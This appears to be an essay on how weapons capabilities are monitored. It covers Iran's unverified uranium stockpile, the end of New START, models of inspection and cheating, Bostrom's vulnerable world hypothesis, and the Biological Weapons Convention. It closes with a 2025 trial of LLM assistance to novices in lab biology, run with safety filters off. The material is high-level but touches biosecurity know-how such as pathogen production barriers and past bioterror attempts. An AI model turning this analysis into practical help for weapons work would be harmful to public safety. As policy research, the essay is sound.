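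The agency has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) traces the usual figure, 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, to an estimate for 13 June 2025. That amount would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with IAEA head Rafael Grossi's warning that it could supply up to ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month under the agency's guidelines, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026 they had not verified it for 17 months.

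The bombing thus removed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, but it also caused the world to lose most of its knowledge about the uranium Iran had already enriched. Enriched uranium is harder to monitor than the plant that produces it, because a truck can carry a few hundred kilograms of it away.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports further hits on nuclear facilities. In June the IAEA's board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the board met in November. Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling.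 Iran replied that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening new attacks, and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

Iran may leave the treaty. Its lawmakers were pressing for a withdrawal bill in September (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). In late November, the chairman of parliament's national security committee said such a bill would pass quickly once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Iran would be the second country to leave, and the first to do so after two nuclear powers bombed it while it was a member.

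### The end of New START

Limits on existing arsenals require a different sort of monitoring, since both sides already have the bomb. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. New START, in force from 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. Each side could inspect sites on the other's territory up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged data on their forces.

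Such a limit can tolerate some cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when the other side has a hundred of its own. For the same reason, New START's inspectors could leave gaps that would be unacceptable in a world without nuclear weapons.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

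In late September the Kremlin said that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). This agreement falls far short of a verifiable limit. Satellite images still show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

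### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms control could save rivals a great deal of money, and inspectors with enough access could catch almost any cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that states nonetheless rarely agree to arms control because the openness needed to prove compliance can also help an enemy attack.

They model a state that might secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, a deal deters cheating if

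[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the cheater would lose. *G* is the value of having the new weapon relative to being punished, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. Better monitoring raises τ, so if monitoring had no drawbacks, the rivals could always find a level of it that deterred cheating.

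But monitoring may also improve the rival's prospects in a war. Inspectors might learn where the air defences are or how few shells are in store. Past some level of openness, the rival would do better to attack than to keep the deal, so the monitored state won't open up that far. A deal is possible only if monitoring can deter cheating without making attack the rival's better choice.

Their most striking example is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. It mostly blocked access to Saddam's palaces and to the offices of a security service that guarded him and had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was then trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had something to hide, and the United States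 invaded in 2003.

The two superpowers got around the problem when they could check a limit from outside or narrow what inspectors saw. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after spy satellites made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos. Mobile missiles were harder to count because they could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on more limited inspections. At a missile plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Proposals to verify limits on AI chips borrow from this kind of arms control.

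The theory explains these choices of what to limit better than it explains why rivals agree at all. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had many other reasons to want better relations with the West. Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but it does not show that fear of exposure decided their outcomes.

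Still, the theory fits Iran's position in 2026 well. The 2015 deal gave inspectors close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defended that gap, arguing that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack. Iran has been attacked twice since then, giving it more reason to fear inspectors and other governments more reason to insist on them. Its refusal to admit them would look the same whether it were hiding uranium for a bomb or only protecting what is left from another strike, an ambiguity that outsiders misjudged in Iraq.

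Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. The IAEA is meant to be one, but this works only if the inspected state trusts the agency to keep its secrets. Iran's complaints about confidentiality suggest that Iran does not.

### When the plant gets smaller

Technical progress has already made uranium enrichment plants smaller and harder to detect. Modern centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, the method the United States relied on for most of the Cold War. Iran put a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Western intelligence agencies found it before it was finished, so monitoring still worked, but it required spies and satellites as well as IAEA inspectors.

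Laser enrichment, which Bostrom gives as an example of a technology worth forgoing, could make the next plants smaller still. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assess the proliferation risk before licensing such plants. The commission licensed a commercial laser plant in 2012 and rejected the society's petition the following year. Laser enrichment had already been done in secret. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich an amount of uranium far too small for a weapon, without telling the IAEA. It made the disclosure after bringing an Additional Protocol into force.

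The danger may be limited. Governments have worked on laser enrichment since the 1970s, and the United States spent about $2 billion on one version before abandoning it in 1999. States that wanted a bomb have found centrifuges easier, and a licensed laser plant might be as easy to inspect as any other. But the worry is that commercial success would train specialists, create suppliers and prove to other countries that the method works, which would make a hidden plant more likely to succeed.

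Coe and Vaynman's condition implies that even modest technical progress can sharply raise the detection rate a deal needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 10 to a state, a bomb is worth 50 and an attempt costs 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the deal deters cheating as long as the rival detects at least a third of unfinished attempts. If better technology doubles the chance of success to 20 per cent, the rival must detect almost nine in ten. To detect that many, inspectors would probably need to enter many more buildings, including military ones, and the state might fear those inspections more than it valued the deal. Gan's model of a shrinking response window omits this drawback, since it counts only the resources that monitoring consumes.

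So far the plants have shrunk slowly enough for monitoring to adapt. In the more than forty years between Oak Ridge and the exposure of Iraq's hidden programme, governments gained satellites and inspectors gained better instruments. The IAEA then had another decade or so to expand its methods before it had to deal with Iran's centrifuges. A production method that worked in an ordinary warehouse, with equipment that many industries buy, would leave little visible from above. Inspectors would have to track purchases and specialists instead, most of them unconnected to weapons.

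## Weapons that anyone could build

Nuclear monitoring depends on the lucky fact that bomb material is hard to produce. Nobody knew how hard it would be until physicists had worked out how a bomb could function. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if bombs had turned out to be simple to make.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines an alternative history in which Szilard also realises that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass.

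The discoverer tries secrecy first, which requires persuading the physicists most likely to have the same idea to stop publishing. Few will agree unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Silence also doesn't stop others from finding the method themselves. As physics advances, finding it takes less talent, until any inventive science student could do it.

Suppose Szilard then convinces the American government, which bans nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. Officials can't defend the ban in public without hinting at the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed students and professors start guessing why. Some guess correctly, and a few of them reveal the secret to impress colleagues or publish it because they oppose the ban. Spies carry the secret abroad, where other scientists would have discovered it anyway.

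The remaining option is to confiscate the materials. Bostrom thinks a government could win support for this once explosions had destroyed a few cities. But no modern society can do without metal, and glass, unlike an enrichment plant, has countless ordinary uses. The police could seize batteries and window panes, but some people would hide batteries, and pieces of glass would lie around for a long time.

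In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity. Informants and constant surveillance enforce the ban, and the police may execute anyone who has forbidden materials. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb. The danger returns once survivors relearn how to make glass and generators.

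Bostrom's scenario is bleak partly because he chose every condition to make it so: the materials are everywhere, the method is simple and no defence exists. A real technology might meet only one or two of these conditions, in which case a ban on materials or a good defence could work.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises from this example. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

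Nick Bostrom uses the term "semi-anarchic default condition" for a world order with three features, all of which exist today. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, while a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too.

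Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because even a disaster of this size could justify drastic changes in policing and government.

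Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely ever to appear. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology people might ever develop.

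Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants may never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once they understand enough chemistry, one person with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without any warning in its history.

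Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology devastates civilisation by accident, although the people who used it had agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Experts do make such errors. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.
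- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful states gain from using a weapon that could devastate civilisation. This might have happened in the Cold War if submarines had been easy to track, since each side could then have hoped to destroy the other's missiles first.
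- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each have reason to do slight damage, and the total is devastating.

Monitoring individuals matters most for Type-1 vulnerabilities, because a government that knew everything about its citizens might still launch a first strike, and governments can usually fine polluters after the fact.

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. Most cities would probably survive that. If the same team could produce a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would last only a few years. At the other extreme, if an ordinary person could easily build a hydrogen bomb, no one person could devastate civilisation, but hundreds might each destroy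 a city. They would not need to know each other, so the police could not find them by infiltrating a conspiracy.

### How much monitoring can miss

The burden on monitoring follows from four quantities. Let *N* be the number of people capable of an attack and *w* the share of them who are willing to carry one out. Then *Nw* people are both capable and willing. If a share *a* of them try in a given year, there are *Nwa* attempts. If monitoring misses a share *m* of the attempts, and every attempt that it misses succeeds, then

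expected successes a year = *N* × *w* × *a* × *m*.

Bostrom suggests that people whom no punishment would deter could well make up more than a millionth of the population, so this illustration sets *w* at one in a million. It also assumes that a tenth of the willing try each year and that society will accept one success a century, or 0.01 a year.

| Capable people | Willing people | Attempts a year | Share of attempts that monitoring may miss |
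|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | all of them |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 800 | 0.00125% |

With 100,000 capable people, society could meet the target without any monitoring. With a million, it would have to catch nine attempts in ten, which might be possible with good police work. With a billion, it would have to miss no more than one attempt in 10,000.

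The formula also implies that, if nothing else changes, the share of attempts that monitors miss must fall as fast as the number of people able to build such a weapon rises. Going from a million people to a billion takes about ten doublings. If each doubling takes five years, monitors have 50 years to become a thousand times less likely to miss an attempt. If each takes one year, they have ten. Nuclear inspectors had more than 40 years to adapt to much slower changes.

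This race has a limit, because the number of people capable of an attack can't exceed the world's population. Monitoring good enough for eight billion capable people would not have to keep improving for that reason. But the harm from each attack could still rise, and society would then want fewer than one successful attack a century.

If a single successful attempt could end civilisation, limiting successes to one a century is a weak target, because a yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up quickly. With a billion people capable of making an attempt, monitors could miss only about one attempt in a million if civilisation is to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

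The target may be stricter than survival requires if each attack destroys only one city. If each bomb killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 bombs to reach Bostrom's threshold for deaths. With eight billion people capable of building one and no monitoring, that would take about eighteen months. Catching 99 per cent of attempts would lengthen that to 150 years, although the economy would probably collapse much sooner.

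It would also be hard to know whether monitoring had met the required standard. Suppose that monitors faced 100 attempts a year and caught all of them for ten years. Those 1,000 catches would still be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 0.3 per cent, which is thirty times the rate allowed for a billion capable people.

### Sotos's estimate of how long civilisations last

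The physician John Sotos built a similar model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) to estimate how long a civilisation would keep sending detectable signals. This duration is one of the terms in the Drake equation for the number of such civilisations in the galaxy. The model's two parameters are *E*, the number of people able to end civilisation, and *P*, the chance that any one of them will do so in a given year.

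If both stay constant and the people act independently, the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)ᴱʸ. The median survival time is then about 0.69 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years. With a million capable people, each of whom has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing it in any year, the median is about 700 years.

To estimate *E* realistically, Sotos counted about 180,000 authors with relevant skills in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. If each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance a year of ending civilisation, the formula gives a median survival time of about 385 years. At one in ten million, it gives about 39 years. Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology.

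He also applies the result to other planets. Half of all civilisations with the same *E* and *P* would be gone after one median survival time, and only about one in 10²⁴ would be left after 80 such periods. If every civilisation develops advanced biotechnology before it spreads between stars, this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Joshua Cooper had suggested a similar explanation in 2013.

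Sotos's *P* combines the last three terms of the formula above, *w* × *a* × *m*. In the worked example, *P* would be one in ten million without monitoring, and monitoring that missed 1 per cent of attempts would lower it to one in a billion. His model therefore allows a civilisation to protect itself, but only if it keeps *P* low for as long as *E* stays high.

The choice of *E* is the weakest part of his estimate for humanity. A scientist who has published on genetic methods cannot necessarily make a pathogen that would end civilisation, and perhaps nobody can. The 180,000 authors are better seen as people who might be able to make one soon after someone discovered how. The answer also depends as much on *P* as on *E*, and nobody has measured *P*.

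### How many people would do it

The danger depends on how willing people are to use such weapons, as well as on how many people have access to them. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres compares a world where almost everyone has access to many doomsday weapons with one where a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. The second world could still be more dangerous if its inhabitants were more willing to use the weapon.

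Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity would solve their problems, whether the reason might be delusion, despair or a private system of belief. A handful is far fewer than the 8,000 people implied by a rate of one in a million. If only eight people were willing, and willingness were no more common among a billion capable people than among everyone else, monitors could miss 10 per cent of attempts instead of 0.01 per cent. The acceptable miss rate therefore differs a thousandfold depending on how many people are willing, which nobody knows.

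Part of the gap comes from counting different things. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four goals such people might have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Many have only one of these goals. The radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it had no use for a weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable. Bostrom's residual is larger because his easy-nukes scenario also includes extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just want to see what would happen.

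Airline pilots offer some evidence, because each of them can kill a hundred or more people without help or preparation. *On doctors' accountability and flight deck safety* discusses deliberate crashes by a Japan Airlines captain in 1982, a Mozambican pilot in 2013 and a Germanwings co-pilot, whose 2015 crash killed 150 people. The Japanese captain had paranoid schizophrenia, and investigators partly blamed an airline doctor who had let him return to duty. At a rough guess of 200,000 airline pilots flying in an average year from 1982 to 2015, these three cases amount to about one crash a year for every two million pilots.

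That is four or five times the rate of attempts in the worked example, among people whom airlines had screened. The rate of attempts to end civilisation is probably lower, because that is a much larger crime than killing a planeload of passengers. Still, the cases show that one attempt a year for every ten million capable people is not an absurd assumption once a weapon is at hand.

### Whether the willing are able

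The formula requires the proportion of capable people who are willing, which may be lower than the proportion in the whole population. Someone with delusions may be unable to finish a long technical project. Kallenborn and Ackerman find that terrorists who wanted to destroy humanity have had far more ambition than ability. Their main example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people and injured thousands.

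Projects that need several people face a further obstacle, since everyone involved must accept the goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman think few ideologies could unite a group behind ending the world. They name three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, the kind of environmentalism that treats humanity as a disease, and a philosophy that puts preventing suffering above everything else. They know of no violent group that has adopted the last. They think terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause an existential disaster, at least in the near to medium term.

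A technology that lets one person do the work of five removes this obstacle. It also makes plots harder for the police to detect, because they often learn of them from people the plotters tried to recruit. The record of incompetent terrorists is therefore reassuring about weapons that need a team of experts, but it is weak evidence about a weapon as simple as the one in Bostrom's scenario. How close real biology comes to that scenario is a separate question.

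### Whether defence improves too

The formula assumes that an attack succeeds whenever monitoring misses it. If defences stop nine in ten of the attacks that monitors miss, monitors can miss ten times as many without more attacks succeeding. Defences also work against attackers whom nobody suspects.

Nielsen points out that the danger of a technology depends on the conditions around it. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building codes. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on whether people's immune systems can already fight it. A method that would be ruinous today might therefore do little harm in a better-prepared society.

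Bostrom accepts that a society stops being vulnerable to a weapon once it can afford to prevent unacceptable damage, but he doubts that a sufficient defence against nuclear weapons is possible. Sotos expects defences against engineered pathogens to lag behind the attackers. Neither can know whether attack or defence will prevail with a technology that nobody has invented. But an attacker can choose when and how to strike, while the defence has to be in place beforehand, so a society that relies on defence alone risks having prepared for the wrong attack.

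### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's argument in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People in the technology industry were saying that guns, bombs, germs and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

He quotes two people who had looked for a trend in the damage that small actors can do. Kevin Kelly argued in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, an AK-47 scored about as high as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons also needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend for small actors.

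According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. That growth came from large national programmes, so it does not show that individuals became more dangerous.

Hanson's objection is strong against the view that the world is already moving towards easy nukes, but weaker against the hypothesis itself, which concerns a discovery that has not happened yet. In Bostrom's scenario, a chart of the harm done by individuals would have been flat until the week after Szilard's walk. Kelly's claim also leaves out pilots, who can kill more people in a few minutes than a lone swordsman could, although an arsonist in a crowded wooden town might once have killed as many.

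Cost gives some reason to think the lack of a trend might not last. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. An American B83 bomb, including development, costs about $8,000 per kiloton. Nuclear weapons stay out of private hands because the material for them is hard to produce, and better methods could make that easier.

Hanson also warns that bad cases make bad law. Unlikely disasters that stronger government might prevent are hard to weigh against unlikely disasters that it might cause, and he objects that Bostrom says almost nothing about the second kind. Bostrom admits the omission and claims only to have found one reason in favour of stronger policing and global governance. That reason must be weighed against the danger of tyranny, which is especially serious for the "High-tech Panopticon", his sketch of a system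 that watches everyone all the time.

### Mapping dangerous technologies in advance

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes dealing with dangerous technologies before anyone discovers them. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which is the black one that destroys civilisation. Ćirković replies that technologies depend on one another, so researchers could map which ones lead to which, identify the dangerous branches and leave them alone. He compares this to car repair, where a mechanic does not need to know every part of a car, only what the groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail.

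The obvious objection to mapping possible technologies is that there are too many complexities to capture. Ćirković answers with failed predictions of impossibility, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. These examples show that sceptics can be wrong, but they give little reason to think that this project would succeed. In 1933 the leading expert on the atomic nucleus dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", so a map he drew then would have ruled it out. According to Nielsen, Admiral William Leahy said as late as 1945, speaking as "an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

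A good map, however, would show malicious people where to look. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk in this way. For each dangerous branch they found, the mappers would face Szilard's choice between explaining the danger and keeping it secret. A rough map that only marked whole fields for closer oversight would be safer to publish and could still help governments decide where to monitor.

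### Reducing the number of willing people

Ćirković also proposes to shrink the apocalyptic residual by studying and reversing radicalisation. He suspects that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of the people in it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel is weak evidence for how people become mass murderers, but the proposal does not depend on it.

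Bostrom thinks that even halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next such technology will be. Devastation would take about 1,200 willing people if each could kill a million, but only two if each could kill a billion. Cutting the residual from 1,000 people to 500 prevents devastation only if the number required lies between 500 and 1,000. A halving covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale across three factors of ten, halving the residual helps in about 10 per cent of cases, and across six factors of ten, in about 5 per cent.

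This argument leaves out time and monitoring. If a hundred attacks succeed every year and each could end civilisation, cutting them to fifty makes no difference. But if monitoring already limits successful attacks to one a century, halving the number of people willing to attack reduces that to one every two centuries, which is as useful as halving the share of attempts that monitors miss. Reducing the number of willing people is therefore valuable alongside good monitoring, but a poor substitute for it.

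Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which heavier surveillance turns into creeping totalitarianism and radicalises more people. If a stricter system halves the share of attempts that monitors miss, but also breeds enough resentment to double the number of people willing to attack, the expected number of successes stays the same.

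## Biological weapons and a skill that is spreading

Biological weapons are the existing weapons closest to Bostrom's "easy nukes". Microbes multiply, so a small sample can become a large one, and the equipment that grows them for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Producing them doesn't require a vast plant to separate a rare material from a common one, as enriching uranium does. The main obstacle has been skill, which inspectors cannot lock up or weigh as they can nuclear material.

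### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It has 189 members, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). All of them promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and unlike the nuclear treaty, the convention makes no exception for the great powers. Members may still keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, including defensive ones such as testing a vaccine, so whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty depends largely on what its scientists intend.

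The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection agency like the IAEA. A small office in Geneva collects yearly declarations, but many members don't file them. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

Nuclear-style accounting would not work for biological weapons even if members agreed to it. An inspector can check whether 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, but there is no equivalent quantity for pathogens, because they can be grown from a small sample. Staff can also destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and grow another after they leave.

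### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it on the first day and then expanded its weapons programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. Some of this medical work was real, which made the weapons work harder to detect. By the late 1980s the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

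In April 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some eminent Western scientists found this plausible. American intelligence suspected the laboratory but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the weapons programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described what he had worked on. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

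Other governments thus took 17 years to learn of the largest known violation of the treaty, and they did so only through an accident and a defector. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to let each other visit sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never admitted foreigners to its main military laboratories. The US State Department says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

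Inspectors did better in Iraq. After the 1991 war, a United Nations team noticed that the country had imported far more of one laboratory supply than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme. So inspection can work in biology if inspectors can trace purchases as well as visit buildings. But that team worked in a defeated country under Security Council orders, and no member of the convention has volunteered for anything similar.

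### From the failed protocol to the talks of 2026

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant laboratories, routine visits, and investigations when one country accused another. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its biodefence work and its drug companies' secrets. That December it tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the talks collapsed.

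The first objection had some force, because Soviet institutes had convincingly disguised a weapons programme as medical work. The second is a form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in nuclear arms control, except that it involves commercial secrets as well as military ones. But the protocol could have been useful even if it missed some violations. Analysts could have compared regular declarations with purchases and satellite images, and a country that hid a large laboratory would have risked an investigation. Rejecting the draft left members with almost no way to check compliance.

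Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the group's August meeting in Geneva. By then, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of their draft report, including text agreed only in informal talks. They had five working days left, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 7–11 December 2026. The group works by consensus, and no paragraph binds any member until all members accept the whole report. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

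Export controls are among the most contested remaining issues, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale. The draft would also create a standing mechanism for scientific advice, on which delegates have made good progress.

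Even an agreement in December would not produce inspectors, because on verification the draft proposes only a further working group to discuss what arrangements are possible. The next full review conferences are due in 2027 and 2032, and the chair has warned that some decisions might have to wait for the second. Italy's ambassador, who presided over the 2022 conference, said that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely over half a century. That may be right, but few people outside government programmes could have made such a weapon during that time.

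### Aum Shinrikyo

The failed biological attacks by Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, are the best evidence of how much skill used to matter. The cult had thousands of members, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and several followers with scientific training, including one who had done graduate work in biology. From 1990 it tried repeatedly to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. The cult turned to chemical weapons, which worked better.

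The police did not stop the biological work. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings in Tokyo, but the officials who came to look did not recognise an attempted attack. Investigators worked out what had happened only after the subway attack. In the detection formula's terms, monitoring missed every attempt, and people survived because the cult was not one of the capable actors.

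In 2001, anthrax letters sent through the American post killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, acting alone, but a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence by itself could not prove this. If the FBI was right, one expert with a good laboratory killed people with a biological weapon, which a rich organisation without that skill had failed to do a few years earlier.

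### Whether AI can supply the skill

Some of the other barriers have already fallen. Around 2000, a gene made to order cost roughly $10 per base pair, the unit of DNA length. By the early 2020s it cost less than ten cents. The price halved about every three years, faster than the cost of uranium enrichment ever fell. Using the DNA still takes laboratory skill, however, and many of the people who worry about AI worry that it will teach novices that skill.

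Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in summer 2025. Participants used a harmless virus and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the ordinary internet.

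Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

With only nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for many more people to finish, and outside forecasters had also expected more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong records of prediction. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it.

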